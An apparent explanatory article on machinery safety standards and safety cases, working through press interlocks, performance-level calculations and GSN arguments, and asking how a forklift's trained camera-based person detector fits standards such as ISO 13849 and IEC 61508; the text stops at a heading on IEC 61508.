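# Safety cases in machinery safety standards, and their use for machines with learned components

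## Machines, safety functions and the standards that govern them

Machinery safety is the branch of engineering that keeps presses, robots, saws, trucks and other powered equipment from injuring people. Manufacturers work largely from published technical standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). As electronics and software have taken over more of a machine's protective functions, a growing share of these standards addresses how far people can rely on these systems.

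Some industries also use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-related electronics, requires one, but ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, which engineers apply to the control systems of machines, do not. This difference matters more now that developers want machines to rely on components trained from data to detect people in their path.

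### A press and a forklift

If an operator feeds a metal-forming press by hand, a cage around the tool would make the job impossible, so the builder puts a light curtain across the opening. The curtain is a row of light beams running from emitters to receivers. When a hand breaks a beam, the receiver stops detecting light, the control system cuts the drive, and the press stops before the hand reaches the tool. The curtain doesn't have to distinguish a person from an object, because a sleeve or a broom handle that breaks a beam can safely stop the press too.

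One example is a driverless forklift in a warehouse where people also walk. The standard for such vehicles, ISO 3691-4 (*Industrial trucks*, 2023), calls the system that detects people in the truck's path "personnel detection means" and a stop triggered by a protective device a "protective stop". According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, the brakes must be able to stop the truck within the detection range. A familiar way to detect people is a laser scanner, which reacts to anything that reflects its light inside a set zone, but this forklift uses a camera instead. Software trained on many labelled pictures checks the camera image for people, and if someone is in the path, the controller commands a protective stop. The controller, the brakes and the parts between them are conventional.

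The person detector is a learned component: a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than explicit programming. Adler and Klaes, of the German institute Fraunhofer IESE, similarly reserve the term AI for software parts that nobody explicitly programmed and that are hard to interpret (*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, 2022).

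The forklift example is invented but plausible. Fraunhofer IKS argues for AI-based person detection on the grounds that fences and light barriers protect workers but make a plant less efficient. Its *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera-based detector meant to outperform the light barrier. This is a developer's account of its own project, but it shows why there is demand for such systems.

### Hazards, risks and the three steps

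ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), which engineers call ISO 12100, provides the field's vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health. The closing tool of the press is a hazard whether or not anyone stands near it, and so is a moving forklift carrying a tonne. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so two identical presses can carry different risks. An operator who reaches into the tool every eight seconds is far more likely to lose a finger than one who reaches in twice a month to clear a jam, although the injury would be the same.

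Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces the ISO text unchanged and sets out the procedure. The designer first defines the limits of the machine: who will use it, where, for what, and with what foreseeable misuse. For example, the analysis should cover a warehouse worker who cuts across the truck's lane to save time, because that behaviour is predictable. The designer then lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides whether to reduce it. Designers assume that any hazard will eventually hurt someone if nobody acts on it, and they may not treat a clean accident record as proof of low risk.

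To reduce a risk, the designer must follow the three-step method in order: design the hazard out, guard against what remains, then warn users about any remaining risk.

Designing out a hazard means changing the machine itself. A builder can widen the gap between two moving parts so that they cannot crush a hand, or narrow it so that no hand fits in. On the forklift, it might mean a lower top speed, a lighter truck and no sharp edges at shin height. This is the only step that can remove a hazard altogether. ISO puts it first because such measures tend to keep working, whereas guards fail and people bypass them or skip instructions. Designing out a hazard usually reduces performance. Adler and Klaes give the example of a robot that works beside people. A permanent cap on the speed and force of its gripper makes it safer but worse at its job, while a protective function that slows it only when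 someone comes close would reduce its performance much less.

Guarding covers physical barriers and protective devices. If nobody needs to enter the danger zone in normal running, the designer should fit a fixed guard, which is simple and hard to get wrong. If people need frequent access, the designer should use something else, such as a gate that stops the machine when it opens, or what ISO calls sensitive protective equipment (light curtains, laser scanners, pressure-sensitive mats and trip bars). On their own, these devices do not give enough protection on machines that eject material, take an unpredictable time to stop, or cannot stop partway through a cycle. For example, if a press always completes its stroke once started, a light curtain would detect a hand but could not stop the stroke.

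The designer's last step is to tell users about any remaining risk through signs, signals, the instruction handbook and recommended training. This information must not replace design or guarding, so a manufacturer cannot paint a line on the floor instead of fitting the forklift with person detection.

Machines use electronic protection mainly for guarding. A bolted cage protects people just by being there, but a light curtain does so only if its sensor, logic and brake all work in time whenever a hand comes through. According to Adler and Klaes, a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508 applies once a protective mechanism depends on electrical, electronic or software means.

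The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 does not separate the steps this clearly, since it lists the design of control systems under the design step. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the next edition, moves control system design to guarding and brings machine learning into the scope. The draft is not yet in force, so designers still work from the 2010 edition. IBF Solutions, a machinery compliance firm, reported that the vote went against adopting the draft. A third draft followed in the summer of 2026, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards institute's notice of that draft, gives 14 September 2026 as the closing date for comments.

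### Safety functions and how they fail

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping a press when a hand interrupts a light beam is a safety function, as is stopping a forklift to avoid hitting a person, but counting finished parts is not.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions. Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, links the term to units "operating correctly in response to their inputs". Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* illustrates it with an electric motor that may overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the current in time is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to anything.

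Engineers specify what each safety function must do and how dependably it must do it. In an overview of IEC 61508, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within two seconds once the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and reliably enough to cut the risk of rupture by a factor of 150. For the forklift, the equivalent might be that the truck must stop before contact whenever a person stands in its path, with a limit on how often it may fail to do so. ISO 13849 grades this dependability in performance levels and IEC 61508 in safety integrity levels. In both standards the grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so a very reliable brake cannot make up for a poor detector.

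A safety function can fail to act, but Adler and Klaes point out that acting at the wrong moment can be dangerous too. A forklift that brakes hard for a shadow could drop its load, so ISO 3691-4 requires, according to ANSI's summary, that the load stay within set limits even during a protective stop.

Failures fall into two groups. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, and engineers can predict its timing only statistically. For example, a relay contact in the press control may weld shut after millions of operations, or an emitter in the light curtain may burn out. A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design, software or use, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a designer miscalculates the stopping time of the press and mounts the curtain too close to the tool, every press of that model has the flaw from its first day, and replacing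 parts will not fix it.

In the 1970s designers worried mostly about random hardware failures. Systematic failures became more important as systems grew more complex, and the IEC gives them as the reason for having integrity levels. It cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and on machinery. The study traced 44% of the incidents to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning, so in about two thirds of them the cause was present before the system entered service. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but specification errors lead by a wide margin.

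A trained detector's failures fit these two categories awkwardly. Suppose the detector misses a worker in white overalls crouching beside a pallet of white boxes. No part has worn out, so this is not a random hardware failure. Adler and Klaes note that functional safety standards treat all software faults as systematic. The miss will indeed recur when the same scene does, but there is no faulty line of code to find and correct.

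### The family of standards

ISO sorts machinery standards into three types, A, B and C. Type A standards set out principles for all machines. ISO 12100 is the only one, as Becker, Junginger and colleagues observed in *AI at work* (2021), a survey of standards for AI in the workplace. A type B standard covers one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. A type C standard gives detailed requirements for one kind of machine. Where a type C standard departs from a type A or B standard, it takes precedence for machines built to it.

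ISO 13849, on the safety-related parts of control systems, is a type B standard that applies once a designer following ISO 12100 has decided to rely on a control system. Users have found the move from one standard to the other confusing enough that the committee published a separate guide to it, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2013). ISO 3691-4, the forklift's own standard, is type C and incorporates both ISO 12100 and ISO 13849 by reference, so the forklift's builder has to work with all three types.

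IEC 61508 is outside this scheme. It is a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, not a machinery standard, and IEC lists railway signalling, medical devices, gas burners and emergency shutdown systems among its uses. IEC classes it as a basic safety publication, which other committees use to write their own standards. According to the scope text reprinted by EVS (2010), the Estonian standards body, its requirements apply in those standards only where the committees refer to them or include them. Standards based on it include IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 61513 for nuclear power and IEC 62061 for machinery. A machine builder can therefore use either ISO 13849 or IEC 62061 for the same control system. Many builders also encounter IEC 61508 directly, because they buy sensors and controllers that were developed to it.

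The standard for cars, ISO 26262, rests on the same foundations. Car safety and machinery safety used to have little to do with each other, but in the Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, three engineers from the consultancy Reynolds & Moore describe companies that are now considering using perception modules developed for road vehicles in warehouse robots. They sell help with this transition, so they have a reason to stress its difficulties. Still, a forklift with a camera plainly shares some of a car's problems.

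### What "required" means

No one has to follow a standard just because ISO or IEC publishes it. Standards Malaysia states the usual position at the front of its edition. Use is voluntary unless regulators make it mandatory, and compliance does not give immunity from legal obligations.

A standard becomes binding when a law or contract requires it. A regulation may prescribe it by name, or a warehouse operator may refuse to buy any truck that does not conform to ISO 3691-4. Manufacturers also have reasons to follow standards that are not binding. European law presumes that a product built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers, so most manufacturers have a strong reason to follow it. Becker and colleagues found that IEC 61508 did not have this harmonised status, but that engineers often used it where no harmonised standard fitted. Safety regulators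 also use international standards as a measure of accepted good practice, and a manufacturer who has ignored them may have to explain why after an accident.

The word "required" thus has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A manufacturer who omits something that ISO 13849 requires cannot truthfully claim to conform to the standard, but may still be free to sell the machine. If the law requires it, the manufacturer cannot legally sell the machine without it. Within a standard, only sentences with "shall" express requirements, while "should" marks a recommendation. In ISO 12100, for example, the software of a programmable safety system "shall" satisfy the performance specification for its safety functions, but users "should" not be able to reprogram it.

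Does the forklift's builder have to produce a safety case, as a car maker working to ISO 26262 does? If not, what establishes that the forklift will stop for a person? And where neither a standard nor the law requires a safety case, would requiring one make machines with learned components safer?

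## What a safety case is and how it differs from a compliance file

People use the term "safety case" in two senses. Some use it for the folder of drawings, calculations, test reports and certificates that a machine builder ends up with, but that folder may not contain a safety case in the strict sense.

### The definition

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Assurance cases can also argue for other properties, such as security or reliability. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, 2022) defines an assurance case as an "auditable artefact" containing "a convincing and sound argument for a claim", which must rest on "tangible evidence under a given context". In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are all true and its conclusion necessarily follows from them. No builder could meet that definition literally, because nobody can know that every premise about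 wear, users and software is true. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC/IEEE requires only that the argument establish the claim to a stated level of confidence. The standard also sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so an author can follow it and still produce a weak case.

British defence contractors work to a more practical wording, which limits the claim to a system's safety in a particular use and place. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) calls for a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given ...".

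### The parts

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. "The press is safe" is a claim, but no single test could show whether it is true, so the author breaks it into narrower claims, such as "the press stops within 0.20 seconds of a beam breaking". In a report for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe continuing this process until evidence can directly support or refute each of the lowest claims.

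Evidence is the factual material, such as test records, calculations and inspection reports. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the author should give the scope, uncertainty and assumptions of each item as well as the item itself. For a stopping test on the press, the author would give the test record, the models and tools it applies to, the accuracy of the timer and the competence of its user, and assumed conditions such as a brake in good order. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the result holds for a press in a customer's factory.

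The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to claims. Kelly (2003) calls an argument without evidence unfounded, and he calls evidence unexplained if no argument connects it to a claim. Authors of safety cases often neglect the argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and little explanation of how it relates to the safety objectives. This is Kelly's impression from his own reviews and from talking to practitioners, not a count.

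The context of a claim specifies which machine it covers, in what use, and what its terms mean. Kelly points out that almost anything, even a house brick, is unsafe in the wrong use, so nobody can argue for safety without a context. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on but does not support. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), the previous edition, included "explicit assumptions" in every assurance case. The current edition puts them in the context and in the separate items of evidence. The change matters little as long as authors write their assumptions down, because reviewers can only challenge the ones they can see.

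### Goal Structuring Notation

Authors can write a safety argument in ordinary prose, and ISO/IEC/IEEE prescribes no format. But long prose arguments are hard to follow, and Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial safety case whose cross-references make it nearly unreadable. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for drawing arguments as diagrams.

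The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out six main elements. A goal is a claim, a solution is a reference to evidence, and a strategy explains the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it. Context, assumptions and justifications attach to goals or strategies. A "supported by" arrow leads from a claim to whatever backs it, and an "in context of" arrow leads to the conditions under which it holds. No goal may support itself, even indirectly through other goals.

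Here is a small argument in six nodes that the press stops in time, with invented figures:

- Goal 1: The tool stops before the operator's hand can reach it.
- Context 1, attached to goal 1: One operator feeds the press by hand through the front opening. The light curtain is 500 mm from the tool, and fixed guards close the other sides.
- Strategy 1, supporting goal 1: Compare the shortest time in which a hand can reach the tool with the longest time the press takes to stop.
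- Assumption 1, attached to strategy 1: A hand moves no faster than 2 metres per second, so it needs at least 0.25 seconds to cover 500 mm.
- Goal 2, supporting strategy 1: The press stops within 0.20 seconds of a beam breaking.
- Solution 1, supporting goal 2: The report of 50 stopping tests with the heaviest permitted tool.

If goal 2 and the assumption are both true, the tool has been still for at least 0.05 seconds when the hand arrives.

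Once the argument is written down, a reviewer can challenge it. Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test in which the press took 0.30 seconds to stop. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery that all 50 tests used a new brake, weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false.

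A reviewer might also notice that fingers can slip between two beams before blocking either one. If they get 80 mm past the curtain, the hand has only 420 mm left to travel, which takes 0.21 seconds, so the margin shrinks from 0.05 seconds to 0.01. The builder would probably move the curtain back. The six nodes also leave out cases where the curtain or brake fails to act at all, so a full case for the press needs another branch on control system failures. In GSN, a hollow diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

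The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group itself warns that drawing the diagram doesn't make the argument true. Kelly, who helped develop GSN, reports that companies using it understood each other's arguments better and agreed on them sooner, but gives no measurements.

### Why regulators began to ask for safety cases

Safety cases grew out of British regulation of plants where a single accident could kill many people. They have been used longest in nuclear power, according to *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a history by an Australian offshore safety official. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required operators to obtain a licence, and a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lets the licence holder decide the content and level of detail.

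Chemical plants came next. In 1974, an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people after a badly executed change to the plant. Two years later, a chemical disaster struck Seveso in Italy. From 1984, British manufacturers who handled dangerous substances on a large scale had to write a safety report on what could go wrong and how they would prevent it.

The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases late. On 6 July 1988 a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the earlier regime as rigid regulations that were the same for every installation and that inspectors enforced. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, starting with a requirement that operators submit a safety case for each installation. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament,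 the government accepted his conclusions in November 1990. Under these, the operator would keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare the case, and the regulator would continuously review it. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The industries that suffered these accidents did have safety rules. According to Kelly, the problem in the Piper Alpha and Clapham rail disasters was that designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. A rule can even defeat its own purpose. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) gives the example of a regulation that required water spray over a platform's production deck. Pumps could lift only so much seawater, so covering the whole deck required fine nozzles, which corrosion kept blocking. Much of the deck could not sustain a fire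 anyway. If the company had been free to spray only the areas that mattered, it could have fitted larger nozzles that stayed clear.

A safety case makes this kind of thinking the job of the people who know the plant. Wilkinson argues that the main benefit comes from preparing the case, not from the finished document. While preparing a case for a platform from the 1970s, one operator found long stretches of pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. Such examples show that preparing a case can uncover real hazards, but not how often it does.

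Cullen saw the safety case primarily as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, whereas *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) states that its prime purpose is to demonstrate this to the regulator. One document can do both, but an author who writes only to win approval has little reason to look for evidence that the operations are unsafe.

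Britain extended the requirement to its railways in 1994, around the time of privatisation. Defence had used safety cases for some years when the Ministry of Defence revised its main safety standard in January 2005. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes the revision, which moved away from mandating specific processes and towards explicit arguments from suppliers.

British regulations of 1965 took the opposite approach to power presses. Nobody could use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. Wilkinson favours safety cases, but he reports that many people credit these rules with a dramatic fall in accidents. He doubts that anyone studied the causes in detail, and believes the rules would have achieved less without active inspectors. Still, the example suggests that detailed rules can work well for a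 familiar machine with a well-understood hazard.

### The documents around a safety case

A press with a light curtain comes with several safety documents, and none of them is a safety case by itself.

| Document | Usual author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Manufacturer | Drawings, risk assessment, calculations and test results, kept to show that the machine meets the law |
| Validation report | Manufacturer or test laboratory | Analyses and tests that compare each safety function with its requirements |
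| Safety manual | Supplier of a component, such as the light curtain | Instructions and limits for installing, testing and maintaining the component |
| Functional safety assessment report | Assessors with the degree of independence that IEC 61508 sets | A judgement on whether the system has achieved functional safety |
| Certificate | Certification body | Confirmation that a product met named requirements |

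All of these can supply evidence for a safety case. The 50 stopping tests might come from the validation report, and the curtain's response time from its safety manual. The assessment report is the most similar to a safety case, because it contains a judgement on the system's safety. But that judgement is an assessor's, made about the builder's work, whereas a safety case is the builder's own argument.

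A safety case is also different from a safety case report. In the UK Ministry of Defence's scheme, the report summarises the argument and evidence, and a reader could in principle use it to find the whole case. The contractor also keeps a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what is being done about it. The log contributes to the safety case but is not a substitute for it.

### A test for telling them apart

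A compliance file is a set of documents showing that a manufacturer has met each applicable requirement. A safety case includes the reasons why the evidence is enough for a particular system in a particular use. For a press, an explanation that would apply equally well to any other press is not specific enough.

Suppose a builder has every document in the table, complete and correct, but no argument. An inspector can tick them all off, and the press is probably safe. But nobody has explained why 50 stopping tests are enough, or why a light curtain with a general certificate suits a press that runs three shifts a day beside a welding station. The bundle therefore fails the test, even if its cover page is titled "Safety case". Kelly likewise writes that someone can have a document called the safety case without having a safety case.

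Some people use the term more loosely. Kelly quotes a Ministry of Defence handbook for ships that defined a safety case as a "comprehensive and structured set of safety documentation", a definition the bundle might meet, and car engineers disagree about how much argument ISO 26262 requires. The stricter usage is more helpful here because, if a complete bundle counts as a safety case, most careful machine builders already have one, and there is little sense in asking whether standards should require one.

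Suppose a second builder writes twenty clear pages with a GSN diagram, but supports goal 2 with a single stopping-time measurement, made on a new press with a light tool. The builder argues that one measurement is enough because the design is simple and the brake's manufacturer has a good reputation. The document passes the test for a safety case because a reader can find the reasons in it. A reviewer still has to judge whether those reasons are good, and a competent one will reject them. It is more natural to call this a bad safety case, as one speaks of a bad legal case, although the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, read literally, excludes unsound arguments.

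That judgement can go wrong when the writing is better than the evidence. Wilkinson reports that some poor installations had safety cases that made them look better than they were, and some well-run installations had poor ones. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who reviewed the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, warns in the speech *Zen and Safety Cases* of compliance-only exercises and decorative "shelf-ware". To guard against thin evidence, the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to use diverse evidence, so that one faulty item cannot undermine the whole argument, and to do engineering work capable of finding counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. For the press, looking for counter-evidence would mean trying to make it stop too late, with a worn brake and the heaviest tool.

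### Implicit and explicit arguments

The builder with the complete bundle may still have good grounds for trusting the press, because other people have already done much of the reasoning. Kelly describes prescriptive requirements as a third party's expression of a safety argument, in which meeting the requirements implies some degree of safety. For example, the hand speed in assumption 1 comes from standards for positioning light curtains. A committee decided what speed to allow for, so the builder can put it into a formula without studying how fast people reach. The builder's file contains the speed but not the committee's reasons for choosing it.

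Adler and Klaes call such an argument implicit. An auditor can check every document that a standard requires without seeing why the documents together demonstrate safety. This is efficient for an ordinary press, where a builder who tried to work out hand speeds from scratch would be more likely to introduce an error than to find one. But nobody working on a particular machine has to ask whether the committee's assumptions hold for it. One such assumption, according to Adler and Klaes, is that safety functions are fairly simple and do not adapt closely to a complex situation, which is true of a light curtain.

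An explicit argument can still draw on a standard. The Ministry of Defence accepts that compliance with standards may sometimes be enough to meet safety requirements, but the contractor should record that belief in the safety management plan for the ministry to agree. In *Safety Argumentation for Machinery Assembly Control Software*, Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues (2024) built a GSN argument from the requirements of ISO 13849 for software that stops driverless haulers when they come too close to manned vehicles in a mine. To make such an argument fully explicit, its author also has to write down why meeting the standard makes this machine safe where it is used, and what assumptions that reasoning depends on. For the press, that might take a few sentences about the operator, the tools and the brake. The forklift's builder would have the much harder task of defending the claim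 that the standard's assumptions also hold for a camera and a trained model that detects people.

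## How ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 establish safety without a safety case

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 use the same basic method. The designer estimates the risk, converts it into a grade for each safety function, and applies the measures that the standard prescribes for that grade. A designer who meets all the requirements may claim the grade without having to write down why meeting them makes the machine safe.

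### From risk to a required performance level

The current edition of ISO 13849-1, the part on design, dates from 2023. It has been a harmonised standard in Europe since May 2024, according to Pilz, a maker of safety controls. The designer begins with a written specification of every safety function. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, lists what belongs in it, including the event that triggers the function, the machine's reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour on loss of power and the conditions for restarting. Designers must also give workers as little reason as possible to defeat the function, and review the specification before starting on the hardware. Reviewing it this early makes sense because the specification was the most common source of the incidents in the British study.

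Suppose the press has a hinged guard across its front instead of a light curtain. About once a minute, the operator opens the guard to swap a finished part for a blank. An interlock, a switch that responds to the guard's position, detects that the guard is open. The control system then stops the tool and keeps it still until the guard closes.

The designer has to decide how dependable this function must be, and ISO 13849 calls the answer the required performance level, or PLr. An annex offers a risk graph, a decision tree with three questions. Lundteigen (2026) sets them out in *Machine safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology:

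- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal?
- Is exposure to the hazard rare or brief, or is it frequent or long?
- Could the person avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly at all?

The three least serious answers lead to PL a and the three most serious to PL e. On the press, the tool would crush a hand, the operator reaches in every minute, and the stroke is too fast to dodge, so the function needs PL e. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw whose operator occasionally opens a door to clear out shavings. The injury would be serious, but the operator can see the blade and has room to step back, so the graph gives PL d.

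Competent designers could disagree about whether someone would have room to step back. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849 narrows that disagreement by treating harm as unavoidable if the hazard develops quickly, leaves no space to escape or is hard to perceive. The risk graph also assumes that the hazardous event will occur. A designer who considers it unlikely may lower the requirement by one level, but must justify and document the decision. If a type C standard sets the level for a kind of machine, the designer uses that level instead of deriving one from the graph.

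### Failure frequencies, categories and diagnostics

Each performance level has a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. The table lists the ranges and corresponding SILs from Lundteigen, with the frequencies also converted into years.

| PL | PFH (per hour) | One dangerous failure in about | Rough SIL counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
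| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | SIL 3 |

These are averages over many machines. A PFH of 10⁻⁶ means that about nine machines in a thousand will fail dangerously in a given year, not that a switch will last 114 years.

The designer can't reach a performance level by calculation alone, because the standard also limits the structure of the control system to five categories. Category B is a single chain of sensor, logic and output, built on basic safety principles. Category 1 is the same chain with well-tried components, and DGUV notes that complex components can never count as well-tried. Category 2 adds equipment that tests the chain. The tests must run at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, or run when it is needed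 and still prevent the harm. Category 3 normally has two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the function. Category 4 must also withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

Three other properties determine the PFH. The first is the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD) of each channel, in years. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself. Below 60% it counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high. Parts that fail more often weigh more heavily in the average. In one version of Lundteigen's saw, the door switch has 60% coverage and the contactor, the heavy relay that cuts the motor's power, has 75%. The average is 73.6%, close to the contactor's figure, because the contactor fails ten times as often. (Lundteigen calls 73.6% medium, but it is low by the bands in the same text.)

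The remaining property is resistance to common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. If a voltage surge destroys two identical switches at once, the second switch provides no backup. For categories 2 to 4, designers work through a checklist of countermeasures, such as surge protection, and document their assessment.

### A guard interlock, step by step

Suppose the press's interlock switch has a B10D of 2,000,000 cycles, which means that 10% of such switches will have failed dangerously within that many cycles. An operator who opens the guard once a minute, eight hours a day, 240 days a year, operates the switch 115,200 times a year.

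If a tenth of the switches fail dangerously within two million operations, the average switch should manage about ten times as many before it does so. Dividing those 20 million operations by the yearly number gives the mean time to dangerous failure:

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year) = 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 115,200) ≈ 174 years

The formula treats the failure rate as constant, which is reasonable only until the switches start to wear out. The standard therefore limits how long a switch may stay in service to T10D, which here is 2,000,000 / 115,200, or about 17.4 years. ReeR's *Computation of the MTTFD*, a note from a manufacturer of safety devices, compares this figure with the 20-year mission time that the standard assumes for a machine. Because T10D is shorter, the press's owner has to replace the switch during the press's life.

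For a single channel, the standard caps MTTFD at 100 years. At 8,760 hours per year, the PFH is 1 / (100 × 8,760), or about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is PL c. Without the cap, the MTTFD of 174 years would give a PFH of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range for PL d. The committee has in effect decided that a single untested channel should not get beyond PL c, however good its parts are.

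The press needs PL e, so it needs a different structure. Omron's *PFHD and PL* reproduces the standard's own table of PFH values, in which the designer looks up the category, the diagnostic coverage and the MTTFD. These are the entries for 100 years, with the last column calculated from them:

| Category | Diagnostic coverage | PFH (per hour) | PL | Dangerous failures a year in 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
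| 1 | none | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 10 |
| 2 | low | 5.28 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 4.6 |
| 2 | medium | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 2.0 |
| 3 | low | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 0.9 |
| 3 | medium | 4.29 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 0.4 |
| 4 | high | 2.47 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 0.2 |

In category 3 the guard has two switches, and the controller compares them. If only one switch reports that the guard has opened, the controller stops the press and prevents it from restarting. Without the comparison, one switch could stick in the closed position unnoticed, because the other would still stop the press until it failed too. Much of the second channel's benefit therefore depends on the diagnostics. The interlock reaches PL e with medium diagnostic coverage but falls just short with low coverage. IDEC, another component manufacturer, lists the same 4.29 × 10⁻⁸ and PL e for products with an MTTFD of 100 years and 90% coverage.

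Common-cause failures limit the gain from better diagnostics. If 2% of dangerous failures affected both switches at once, they alone would contribute about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, nearly all of the category 4 figure.

The interlock is also only one part of the safety function. The controller and the contactors that cut the drive have their own PFH values, and the designer adds all three. If each part has category 3 and a PFH of 4.29 × 10⁻⁸, the sum is 1.29 × 10⁻⁷, so the function achieves only PL d, although each part reaches PL e. With three category 4 parts at 2.47 × 10⁻⁸, the sum is 7.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the function achieves the PL e that the press needs.

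The results are less exact than they look. IDEC's *Order of actions and safety principles*, a worked example for an emergency stop, uses a B10D of 2,000,000 and a coverage of 99%, both taken from tables in the standard rather than measured on the machine. Where a manufacturer has published only the number of cycles to failure of any kind, the designer may assume that half of the failures are dangerous and double the number. Designers can use the calculation to compare designs and reliably identify a weak one, but the third digit of the result means little. Designers who find the table too rigid or too cautious can use the formulas in ISO/TR 13849-3, a 2026 technical report that models how channels fail and how diagnostics detect the failures.

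### Software and other systematic failures

If the programmer misreads the specification and the control program therefore ignores the guard whenever the press is in set-up mode, the PFH is still 7.4 × 10⁻⁸, because it covers only random hardware failures. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues note in their work on mining haulers that engineers can predict failure rates for hardware but have difficulty doing so for software. ISO 13849 therefore sets no numerical target for software faults and instead prescribes how to develop the software.

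The 2023 edition explicitly requires a functional safety plan, which sets out the activities from specification to modification and who is responsible for them. The software follows a V model, in which each design step has a matching test. DGUV describes a shorter, two-stage version for simple application programs. A builder may use it when the program only connects ready-made, validated function blocks in a restricted language, as most programs for safety controllers do.

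The work required of developers depends on the performance level. An annex lists the mandatory and recommended measures for software at each level, treating a and b as one. According to Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues, reviews and functional tests are compulsory at every level. Higher levels call for extended functional tests and for semi-formal descriptions of data and control flow, such as diagrams whose symbols have fixed meanings. If two channels run software developed in different ways, the developers may treat each program as one level lower, since the same mistake is unlikely to be in both.

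The rules on electromagnetic interference are especially prescriptive. A nearby welding set, for example, can induce false signals in a controller's wiring. In many cases, the builder may choose from a list of 23 measures, such as shielding and filters, instead of testing the machine against such interference. Each measure is worth 10 to 30 points, and a two-channel system needs 280 points and a single-channel system 230. The builder has to show that the chosen measures reach the required total, but does not have to justify that total.

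### Validation

Before the press leaves the factory, the builder has to validate its safety functions by analysis and testing. DGUV explains that the 2023 edition moved these rules from part 2 of the standard into part 1 because part 2 was less well known. The builder writes a validation plan, then checks the specification, the safety functions, the category, the software, the behaviour under environmental stress and the information for users. Every safety function needs at least one functional test, however simple its structure.

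Analysis of the interlock would include going through the standard's fault lists and working out what happens if a contact welds shut or a wire breaks. To test it, an engineer might disconnect one switch, open the guard, and check that the press stops and will not restart. The standard also allows fault exclusion, which lets the designer disregard a fault considered too improbable, such as a generously sized steel bracket breaking. The designer must justify each exclusion, and no part of the system may reach PL e through fault exclusions alone.

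### IEC 61508: targets and lifecycle

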